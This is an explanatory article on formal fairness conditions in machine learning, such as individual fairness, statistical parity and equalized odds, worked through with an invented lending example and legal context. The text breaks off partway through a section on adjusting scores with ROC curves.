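# Formal models of fairness in machine learning and which of them suit high-stakes decisions

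## The parts of an automated decision about people

Researchers on fairness in machine learning study when decisions that people make with the help of statistical models treat someone unjustly, and they try to write the answer as a formal condition that an auditor could check with numbers. Machine learning here means fitting a model to records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, courts to estimate who will commit a crime while awaiting trial, and welfare offices to estimate whose claim may be fraudulent.

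The field grew fast after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts, of bias against Black people. But psychometricians, who study mental tests, had already been working since the 1960s on what makes an educational test fair, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness conditions, but most combine the same few quantities, which a single loan decision is enough to introduce.

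### What happens to a loan application

The target is the outcome that a decision-maker wants a model to predict. When someone applies for a loan, the target is whether they will repay, which the lender cannot yet know. A target can also lie in the past, as in a fraud investigation, where the claimant has already cheated or not but the office does not know which.

The features are what the lender knows about the applicant. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the common ones for loans, including credit history, income, employment status, loan purpose and size, address, age, marital status and gender. US credit rules restrict the use of marital status and gender.

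A learning algorithm searches the records of past loans for patterns that connect features with repayment. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that the person will repay. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal score to a lookup table that lists how often people with each combination of features had the target outcome. A score of 0.6 therefore means that about sixty of every hundred people with the applicant's recorded features repay. It doesn't show whether this particular applicant will. The score also depends on which features the lender chose to record. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one person can score above another on one set of features and below on a different set.

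The lender still has to decide what to do with each score. It usually sets a cutoff and approves applicants who score at or above it. Most research papers treat the decision as a choice between approving and denying the loan. Real lenders can also offer a longer term or a lower rate, and a court worried about missed hearings can send text reminders or pay for transport instead of detaining people. The formal fairness conditions apply to whichever options the institution has chosen to consider. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can satisfy these conditions even when every option is bad.

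The last part is the consequence, which differs for the lender and the applicant. The lender gains or loses money, while the effect on the applicant depends on what the loan was for. A refusal that ends someone's education does more damage than one that stops them buying a holiday home. Approval can also do harm, and *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives the example of borrowers who default and end up worse off than if they had been refused. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) therefore separates the decision-maker's utility from that of the people decided about. Estimating the utility of those people requires value judgements that the lender's profit figures do not contain.

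### Where unfairness can enter

Some unfairness arises before the model is used. People become loan applicants partly because creditors targeted them with offers, and they become defendants because a police officer arrested them. A test run only on these people will miss any injustice in how they became applicants or defendants. Bias can also arise at many stages of the decision, which is why *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) holds that fairness requires more than a fair prediction model.

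The target may be a poor measure of what the decision-maker cares about, and it may be worse for some groups than for others. Courts want to know about crime, but their records show arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar fault in a health care model that predicted patients' future medical spending from their past spending. African-Americans had been spending less on health services than white patients, so treating spending as a measure of need will underestimate African-Americans' need.

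A target can also preserve old human judgements. At St George's Hospital Medical School, developers built an automated screening system from the records of earlier manual screening. Staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often, and the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, the system continued to mark down non-native applicants even after their English improved.

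Better measurement would not remove every objection, because data can accurately record an unjust world. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and distinguish it from statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. More careful data collection can reduce statistical bias, but societal bias may have no technical remedy.

Unequal data are a separate problem. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records leave out everyone it refused. If loan officers used to refuse most applicants from one group, the model has few cases to learn from in that group and will tend to make larger errors there. Modellers can extrapolate from the people who did get loans, or assume that the refused applicants would all have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues doubt both approaches, because models often perform poorly on kinds of people missing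 from their data, and it is unlikely that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Records can also be less complete for some groups. Immigrant communities in the past often borrowed and repaid informally, so a credit file that covers only bank loans understates their reliability.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, for which law or morality restricts differential treatment. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that race and gender are of special concern because societies have used both to deny people opportunities in many areas of life at once. An employer who rejected left-handed people would also be acting arbitrarily, but left-handed people do not face the same barrier from banks, schools and landlords. For credit, the US list of protected attributes includes race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status,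 age and income from public assistance, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders generally may not consider race or sex at all, but a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it does not count against the elderly.

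Deleting a protected attribute from the data leaves its proxies, which are features that carry information about it, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Some proxies are strong on their own, as a first name is for gender. Others are weak but informative in combination. *Classification* mentions visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when that text was written. Those visits alone reveal little about a person's gender, but a browsing history holds many such facts, and together they identify it fairly well. A model trained without the attribute can then reconstruct it from the other features and produce nearly the same scores as before. A proxy may also predict repayment for ordinary reasons, as income does, so finding one does not by itself show that the lender should drop it.

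Finally, the lender can apply a sound score unequally. The US Department of Justice alleged that in January 1996 Associates National Bank began using lower credit-score cutoffs for people who applied for one of its cards in English, but kept the older, stricter cutoffs for people who applied in Spanish. As a result, some Spanish-language applicants were refused cards, and others got lower credit limits than similar English-language applicants. A federal bank examiner found the discrepancy in April 1997. According to the Department of Justice, the bank denied breaking the law but changed its practice.

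### A lender with two groups of applicants

An invented example makes the later comparisons exact. A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model gives each applicant a score of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, and the scores are accurate in both groups. In each group, exactly 90% of the people who score 0.9 would repay a loan, as would 60% of those who score 0.6 and 30% of those who score 0.3.

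| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | A: would default | B: applicants | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 310 | 1,000 | 510 | 490 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who actually have the target outcome. It is 69% (690 in 1,000) for group A and 51% for group B. The table does not show why the rates differ. Past discrimination or a difference in average age could have produced the same figures.

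Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1. Lending to a person with score *p* then brings an expected gain of *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1, or 2*p* − 1. This is above zero exactly when *p* is above 0.5, so a lender that wants profit approves everyone who scores more than 0.5. The cutoff depends on how much the lender gains from a repaid loan and loses from a default. If a default cost 3, the expected gain would be *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, and the lender would refuse anyone below 0.75, including everyone who scored 0.6.

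With the original stakes, the lender makes 800 loans in group A. Borrowers repay 630 and default on 170, for a profit of 460. In group B, the lender makes 500 loans. Borrowers repay 360 and default on 140, for a profit of 220. The total profit is 680. Also approving the 700 people who scored 0.3 would lose 280 and reduce the total to 400.

Mitchell and colleagues identify three assumptions behind adding up profits in this way. The first is that each loan can be evaluated separately from the others, although refusing one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. The second is that an error of a given kind counts the same whoever it affects. The third is that the lender judges all the cases as one batch, without considering how applicants might change their behaviour once they learn the rule. The example keeps these assumptions so that its numbers are easy to follow.

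### Counting the lender's errors

Accurate scores still leave plenty of mistakes. For group A alone, with the cutoff at 0.5, the outcomes are these:

| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 630 (true positives) | 170 (false positives) | 800 |
| Denied | 60 (false negatives) | 140 (true negatives) | 200 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

"Positive" refers to the lender's decision to approve, and "true" or "false" to whether the decision matched the outcome. Three ratios recur throughout the literature:

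- The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay, 630 of 690, or about 91%.
- The false positive rate is the share approved among people who would default, 170 of 310, or about 55%.
- The positive predictive value is the share who repay among people approved, 630 of 800, or about 79%.

The last two use the same 170 defaulters but sound very different because they divide by different totals. More than half of the people who would default get a loan, but only about a fifth of the loans go bad. Mitchell and colleagues connect the choice of total with a point of view. The true and false positive rates group people by what they would do, which is closer to how applicants see the matter. Positive predictive value groups them by the lender's decision, which the lender knows long before the outcome. The lender can also calculate its positive predictive value from its own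 records once the loans fall due. Outside an invented example, it can only estimate the true positive rate, because no record identifies the creditworthy people it turned away, who number 60 here.

The word "positive" causes a good deal of confusion because a positive decision can help or harm the person it concerns. In this example it grants a loan, which is usually a benefit. In bail, the positive outcome is usually a new arrest, and the positive decision is detention, which is a burden. A false positive in lending is a borrower who defaults, which hurts the lender and often the borrower, while in bail it is a person held in jail who would have committed no crime if released. A false negative in lending is a reliable applicant denied a loan, and in bail it is a released defendant who goes on to harm somebody. The labels can also flip within lending, because many credit models predict default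 and so count it as the positive outcome. *Classification* names this as a frequent source of misunderstanding. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of whom the error harms.

### Two legal terms and two families of conditions

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means an unjustified disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice. A lender that demanded higher scores from women would be practising disparate treatment. A lender that refused everyone in certain postcodes would raise a question of disparate impact if this turned away Black applicants far more often than others and using postcodes did not improve its predictions of repayment.

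Whether the second lender has broken the law depends on the statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment since 1971 and in housing since 2015, but has never ruled on them in credit. Federal credit regulations allowed such claims from 1977 until the CFPB removed that provision in a rule issued in April 2026, which took effect in July. Under the new text, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to stop the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

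Group fairness conditions require some statistic to be equal between groups, such as the share of applicants approved, the error rates, or the share who repay at a given score. To check one, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group and, for most of them, who had the target outcome. Individual fairness requires the decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand, whatever groups they belong to. An auditor can check it only with a similarity metric, a function that measures how alike two people are.

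## Individual fairness as similar treatment of similar people

Philosophers and lawyers since Aristotle have held that like cases deserve like treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this principle into a condition that a computer can enforce. Its motivating example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. A bank could use such a system to steer members of a minority towards worse offers without asking about their race.

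### The condition and its symbols

Suppose *x* and *y* are two people who apply for the same thing. A decision rule *M* gives each of them a probability for every possible outcome, so *M*(*x*) might be a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. The similarity metric *d*(*x*, *y*) states how far apart the two people are for the task at hand, on a scale where 0 means that they are alike in every relevant respect and 1 that they are very different. A second distance, *D*, measures how differently the rule treats them. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

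*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how differently two people may be treated, based on how different they are. When the only outcomes are approval and denial, the simplest choice of *D* is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. If wealth should not count, the metric might put them 0.01 apart. A model that gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7 breaks the condition, because their treatment differs by 0.2.

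Many rules satisfy the condition. For example, a rule that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome satisfies it under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore leave the choice among fair rules to the decision-maker, who supplies a loss function, *L*(*x*, *a*), that measures how bad it is to give outcome *a* to person *x*. An algorithm then searches for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition for every pair of people. Because the expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

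### A lottery for loans

For the lender with two groups of applicants, let *d* be the difference between two applicants' scores. The cutoff at 0.5 breaks the condition, because applicants at 0.6 and 0.3 are only 0.3 apart, yet the first always get a loan and the second never do, a difference in treatment of 1. Moving the cutoff to another point between the scores would not help, because no two applicants are more than 0.6 apart, and any rule that always approves some and always rejects others still creates a difference in treatment of 1. More generally, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that where people's features vary continuously, without gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that pass are those that give everyone the same answer.

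The lender can comply by approving each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their score, so that the difference in treatment between any two applicants equals the difference in their scores. Solving the linear program gives a more profitable lottery, which adds 0.1 to each probability.

| Rule | Chance at 0.9 | Chance at 0.6 | Chance at 0.3 | A approved | B approved | Expected profit | Individually fair? |
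|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 680 | No |
| Chance equal to score | 90% | 60% | 30% | 69% | 51% | 492 | Yes |
| Most profitable fair lottery | 100% | 70% | 40% | 79% | 61% | 532 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 400 | Yes |

Compliance costs the lender at least 148 of its 680 profit. Applicants must also accept a random draw in which some people at 0.3 get loans while some at 0.6 do not. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a formal like-cases rule would also forbid sharp age limits, such as the minimum driving age. But a cutoff leads to opposite decisions for people at 0.501 and 0.499, and few models could measure that difference reliably.

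The amount of randomness the condition requires depends on the units of the metric. Ben-David and colleagues write the condition with a multiplier in front of *d*. If the multiplier were 10/3 instead of 1, applicants at 0.6 and 0.3 would count as 1 apart, and the lender's cutoff would satisfy the condition. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses such a multiplier for choosing a fixed number of candidates. The best fair rule in that setting gives each candidate a chance of selection that rises in a straight line with the score until it reaches 1. If the lender could fund only 1,000 loans, a multiplier of 1 would give its applicants chances of 80%, 50% and 20%. A larger multiplier makes the line steeper and brings the lottery closer to a cutoff. Someone has to choose the multiplier, because facts about repayment don't determine it.

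The choice of *D* matters too. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version that compares chances by their ratio. For two people 0.6 apart, the chances of any outcome may then differ by a factor of at most e^0.6, or about 1.8. Approving people with a probability equal to their score would break this limit, because applicants who score 0.3 would be refused 70% of the time and those who score 0.9 only 10%, a factor of seven.

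### How far apart two groups can end up

The condition also limits the gap between groups, even though it is defined only for individuals. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's, measured as the share of people moved times the distance they move. For example, in group A, 50% of applicants score 0.9, 30% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.3. In group B, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Turning A into B means moving 30% of A's members from 0.9 to 0.3, a distance of 0.6, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

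Pairing each applicant in A with one in B shows why this limits the gap. In 700 of the 1,000 pairs, both people can have the same score, so the condition gives them the same chance. The other 300 pairs match someone at 0.9 with someone at 0.3, whose chances can differ by at most 0.6. The average gap over all the pairs therefore cannot exceed 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Both lotteries in the table reach this limit, while the cutoff produces a gap of 30 points.

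Individual fairness guarantees equal selection rates across groups, known as statistical parity, only when the groups are similar under the metric used to compare individuals. When the groups differ, it allows their selection rates to differ.

### Equal selection rates that wrong individuals

Dwork and colleagues were unwilling to rely on statistical parity instead. Suppose the lender approves 500 people from each group, so the selection rates are equal, but chooses people with scores of 0.9 from group A and 0.3 from group B. In group A, 450 borrowers will repay, but only 150 will in group B, and the lender can later cite the defaults as a reason to refuse people from B. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They had heard of a milder form in hiring, where firms that face audits interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The individual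 condition forbids the lender's scheme because two people with the same score are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of approval.

Ignoring group membership can do similar damage. In one of their examples, a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that looks for talent among finance students will then find the strongest candidates of the majority and the weaker ones of the minority, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate. A metric that takes membership into account can correct this error. They also describe an advertiser who shows a product to minority members likely to want it and to majority members unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but a click on it is a strong sign that the person belongs to the minority.

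Even so, Dwork and colleagues wanted a way to secure equal selection rates when groups differ, which they call "fair affirmative action". Adding this parity requirement to the original condition leaves the lender few options. It would have to give applicants at 0.9 and 0.3 the same chance of approval, and its most profitable choice would be to approve everyone, for a profit of 400. Without parity, however, a hostile lender can use low scores to exclude a minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population but half of all people with low scores, the lender can drive away low scorers with an insulting offer and lose nearly all its minority customers but few others.

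"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes keeping the requirement that similar people get similar treatment within each group, but relaxing it between groups. An algorithm matches each member of the disadvantaged group with a mix of people from the other group, spreading the matches evenly over that group and keeping the total distance as small as possible. Each member then receives the average treatment of their matches, which makes selection rates nearly equal. The distance between matches limits how badly, on average, the requirement fails between groups.

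They also suggest changing the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. They reason that a measured score can miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. Under this metric, an applicant who scores 0.6 and is in the top half of group B would count as the equal of an applicant who scores 0.9 and is in the top half of group A. Whether this is right depends on why group B scores lower, which the scores do not show.

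Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the same tension for cutoffs. Separate cutoffs for each group can equalise selection rates, but then similar people from different groups get different decisions. Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness is only apparent.

### Where the metric comes from

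Everything so far assumes that somebody has supplied the metric *d*. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this assumption one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They say the metric should ideally capture who is truly similar or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the condition "outsources" the problem of defining fairness to whoever chooses the metric. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say practitioners have used individual fairness less than group conditions because the metric is difficult to specify.

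Existing measures are the easiest source of a similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores, combinations of grades and test results, and a cardiology project that finds patients with similar conditions. The lender in the running example uses its own scores. If those scores understate the reliability of immigrants who used to borrow informally, the metric will place these immigrants far from people they actually resemble, and the condition will let the lender treat them worse. Ben-David and colleagues criticise researchers who derive similarity from a model's own output, because this tends to justify the model's decisions after the fact.

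Asking people is more promising. Judges find it hard to put a number on how similar two applicants are, but easier to say whether applicant *i* is more like *j* or like *k*. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, present an algorithm that recovers a metric from such answers. They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences in people's features and in combinations of features. They also assume that judges make random mistakes, most often when *j* and *k* are almost equally far from *i*. A judge picks *k* as the more similar with probability

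1 / (1 + exp(*d*²(*i*, *k*) − *d*²(*i*, *j*))).

The algorithm first estimates the weights roughly, then adjusts them step by step to make the observed answers more probable. An earlier method by Ilvento needed error-free comparisons and some numerical distances.

Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on invented data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. Models trained to be fair under the estimated metric were almost as fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1%. However, the researchers drew the "true" metric at random and simulated the judges' answers instead of asking people. They used hundreds of thousands of answers for a set of 120 invented people, and a lender could hardly collect that many. The results show that the algorithm can recover a metric that judges share, but not that real judges share one.

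Meritocratic fairness, which Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016, avoids distances altogether. It requires that a rule never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, so it needs only a ranking of people. The lender's cutoff satisfies this condition because nobody at 0.3 does better than anybody at 0.6. However, the condition does not limit how much better the more qualified may do, so it does not protect the applicant just below the cutoff. Fleisher adds that oppression affects who acquires qualifications, so a method that follows merit is likely to reproduce the effects of that oppression.

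### Fleisher's objections and the replies to them

Fleisher accepts that similar treatment often matters, but denies that it defines fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but the applicants who could have succeeded there have a just complaint. Defendants also have a just complaint when the makers of a risk tool raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason.

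An institution's own interests protect people from uniformly bad treatment only when it gains from treating them well. A lender has that incentive because it earns nothing if it refuses everyone, but a court that fears blame for releasing dangerous defendants may welcome higher risk scores for everyone.

A better reply draws on the work of Ben-David and colleagues, who hold that fairness always involves comparing people, whereas a wrong that someone suffers regardless of how others fare belongs to what philosophers call non-comparative justice. On this view, the college acts wrongly but not unfairly. This reply preserves the definition by narrowing what it covers, so an institution can meet the condition and still make unacceptable decisions.

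The reply also fails in the cases Räz constructs in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022), where the wrong lies in how people are treated relative to one another. Suppose the lender approves each applicant with a probability of one minus their score. People who score 0.9 then have a 10% chance of approval and people who score 0.3 have a 70% chance, yet the condition holds for every pair. Räz proves that a decision-maker can also reverse only part of the scale, which he calls folding, and still meet the condition. For example, the lender could approve everyone at 0.9 and 0.3 but only 70% of those at 0.6. By folding the part of the scale where one group is concentrated, the lender could put that group's worse candidates ahead of its better ones. Adding meritocratic fairness as a second requirement would block both schemes.

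Räz's work also shows why an auditor should examine final decisions as well as scores. If the lender subtracted 0.2 from every score and kept its cutoff at 0.5, the distances between scores would stay the same, but everyone who had scored 0.6 would be refused a loan. Approvals would fall from 800 to 500 in group A and from 500 to 200 in group B.

Fleisher also objects that a metric learned from human judges can inherit their prejudices. Averaging many judgements cancels random mistakes but not a prejudice that most of the judges share, whether or not they are aware of it. The algorithm of Olson and colleagues is open to this objection because it models the judges' errors as purely random. Fleisher recommends checking group statistics alongside the metric, since a bias too small to notice in any one comparison may be clear in the totals.

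He also argues that the condition is circular as a definition. He imagines two universities whose models both take race into account. The first university's model has learned to prefer white applicants by imitating the admissions committee's past decisions, and this preference accurately predicts success because racism on campus holds Black students back. The second university's model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write down a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Choosing between the metrics requires a prior moral judgement, and anyone who can already make that judgement does not need the condition to work out what is fair.

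The best reply is to stop claiming that individual fairness defines fairness. People make the moral judgements first, record them in the metric, and then use the condition to check thousands of decisions against that record. Fleisher finds this approach promising. It also fits with Dwork and colleagues, who want the metric to be public, because people can dispute a written standard more easily than an admissions officer's unstated one.

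Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. In his example, Bridget and Claire have identical grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and an admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher. The committee would prefer the new Claire to the old one, but it still cannot choose between her and Bridget. Fleisher takes this to mean that Bridget is about 0 away from both the old and the new Claire. But a metric must obey the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The old and new Claire would then also have to be about 0 apart, even though the committee can tell which is better.

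The argument depends on assuming that two candidates are similar if the committee can't decide between them. Bridget and Claire could instead be far apart on the metric because they are very different people, even though neither is the better candidate, and then no contradiction arises. Dwork and colleagues observe that a metric over several attributes need not measure quality. But if Bridget and Claire are far apart, the condition allows the college to give one of them a far better chance than the other, which the committee has no reason to do. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which can leave some people unranked against each other, but notes that it would constrain decisions less.

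He concludes that individual fairness is one tool among many. A clear violation is stronger evidence of a problem than passing the test is evidence that there is none. Räz's cases support this conclusion.

### What one applicant can prove

Group statistics also have a weakness, which Ben-David and colleagues show by asking what makes a notion of fairness individual. They imagine a student whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. The first university made a mistake, but that alone does not make it unfair. The student would have a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school had been admitted with lower grades and test scores.

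Under their formal criterion of finite evidence, a notion of fairness is individual if every violation can be proved from the treatment of a set of people no larger than some fixed number, whoever else applied and however the others fared. The condition of Dwork and colleagues meets this criterion with sets of two. One approved applicant at 0.6 and one refused applicant at 0.3 are enough to show that the lender's cutoff violates it. Two people are also enough to prove a violation of meritocratic fairness. Statistical parity does not meet the criterion, because further applicants could always make the two selection rates equal, so no fixed number of files is enough to prove that they differ. A rejected member of a disadvantaged group can therefore know that the rates are unequal and still be unable to show that their own rejection was unfair.

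Ben-David and colleagues add the postulate that an individual notion of fairness should also identify who was mistreated. The condition of Dwork and colleagues does not do this, because it measures how differently two people are treated but not which of them is treated worse. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a group of similar people in which one is approved and the rest are refused. Everyone refused has a complaint, but the smallest change that satisfies the condition is to refuse the approved person too, which makes one person worse off and helps nobody.

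Lotteries make unfair treatment harder to prove. Two applicants who both score 0.6 can have the same 70% chance of a loan, and one may get it while the other is refused. A refused applicant therefore can't prove unfair treatment from the result of a single draw and needs to know the probabilities.

### Helping the worst-off person

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) takes a different approach to individual fairness, which includes publishing the probabilities. It follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social arrangements should benefit the worst-off. A lottery over possible decisions is maxmin-fair if nobody's expected satisfaction could rise without lowering that of somebody who is no better off. The college that rejects everyone fails this test as long as it has places to give, because it could admit an applicant at nobody's expense.

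García-Soriano and Bonchi use maxmin-fair lotteries mainly to share out the burden of a group requirement. In one example, they rank four men and four women by relevance to a search, and men take four of the first five places. A rule then requires balanced numbers of men and women near the top. The valid ranking closest to the original moves one man down two places and another down one, while the other two men lose nothing. A lottery over four valid rankings gives each man an expected loss of three-quarters of a place, which is better for the man who would have lost two. They also show that maxmin-fair lotteries preserve the order of merit within each group.

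The method needs a measure of satisfaction but no distances between people, and García-Soriano and Bonchi leave the choice of measure to others. That choice affects applicants' chances when a lender has 2,000 applicants and money for 1,000 loans. If satisfaction is the chance of a loan, the maxmin-fair lottery gives every applicant a 50% chance, whatever their score. If it is the chance of a loan minus the applicant's score, the chances are 80%, 50% and 20%, the same as under the straight-line lottery.

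## Equal selection rates and equal error rates between groups

Group fairness conditions compare percentages between groups, so they need no similarity metric. Let *D* = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and *G* be the applicant's group. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share approved among applicants in group A, where the vertical bar means "among".

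### The conditions and their formulas

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

With its cutoff at 0.5, the lender approves 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, define parity as a gap no larger than a small tolerance, ε.

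Conditional statistical parity asks for equal rates only among people who share certain characteristics, *L*, that the decision-maker may legitimately consider:

P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = B), for every value *l*.

If the model's score counts as legitimate, the lender meets the condition, because in both groups it approves everyone who scores 0.9 or 0.6 and nobody who scores 0.3. If nothing counts as legitimate, the condition is the same as ordinary parity. The result depends on which factors *L* includes, and the formula doesn't specify them.

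The four-fifths ratio compares selection rates by division. The lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B) / P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) ≥ 0.8.

The lender's ratio is 50/80, or 0.625, so it fails. Computer scientists often treat this ratio as a test of compliance with US discrimination law. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) argues that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny. Simple examples show both errors. An employer that hires four of five men and three of five women fails, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A bank that approves 99% of one group and 80% of another passes, although it refuses the second group twenty times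 as often.

None of these conditions refers to whether people repay. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only the applicants who would repay and requires equal true positive rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

The lender approves 630 of the 690 reliable applicants in group A (91%) but only 360 of the 510 in group B (71%). Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the corresponding requirement for people who would default, so that false positive rates must be equal too:

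P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Here the lender's rates are 170 of 310 (55%) in group A and 140 of 490 (29%) in group B. Group A does better on both measures if a loan is always a benefit, but its higher false positive rate harms the group if default ruins people.

Bian and You point out that most such measures deal with one protected attribute that has two values. These measures can therefore miss differences between groups defined by more than one attribute. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply for a loan, and the lender approves all the Black women and white men and refuses everyone else. Its selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

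### Two reasons for rejecting statistical parity

Hardt and colleagues think statistical parity is seriously flawed. Their first reason, which Dwork and colleagues gave earlier, is that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing good risks from one group and bad risks from the other. They add that this can happen without malice, because a lender with few past records for a group will have to approve the required number of people from that group more or less at random.

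Their second reason is that parity can rule out perfect decisions. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would approve 690 people in group A and 510 in group B and earn 1,200, but it would violate parity by 18 points. To comply, it would have to refuse 180 people in group A who would repay, or lend to 180 in group B who would default, and either would cut its profit to 1,020. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit perfect decisions, since in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does.

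This second reason holds only to the extent that the target is reliable, and Hardt and colleagues ask anyone using their criteria to check this first.

### How to adjust a finished score

Hardt and colleagues also give a procedure that makes an existing model satisfy either criterion without retraining it. The procedure needs the model's score, each person's group, and past cases with known outcomes.

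The first step is to work out, for each group separately, the false positive rate and true positive rate that every possible cutoff would produce. Plotted on a graph, these pairs form the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The lender's three scores give only a few points:

| Who gets a loan | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
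|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 only | 16% | 65% | 4% | 35% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 55% | 91% | 29% | 71% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second step is to choose between cutoffs at random. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to pick between two cutoffs, its error rates fall halfway between those of the two cutoffs. By changing the odds, it can reach any point on the straight line between them. The lender can therefore achieve any pair of rates between a group's curve and the diagonal line that represents guessing.

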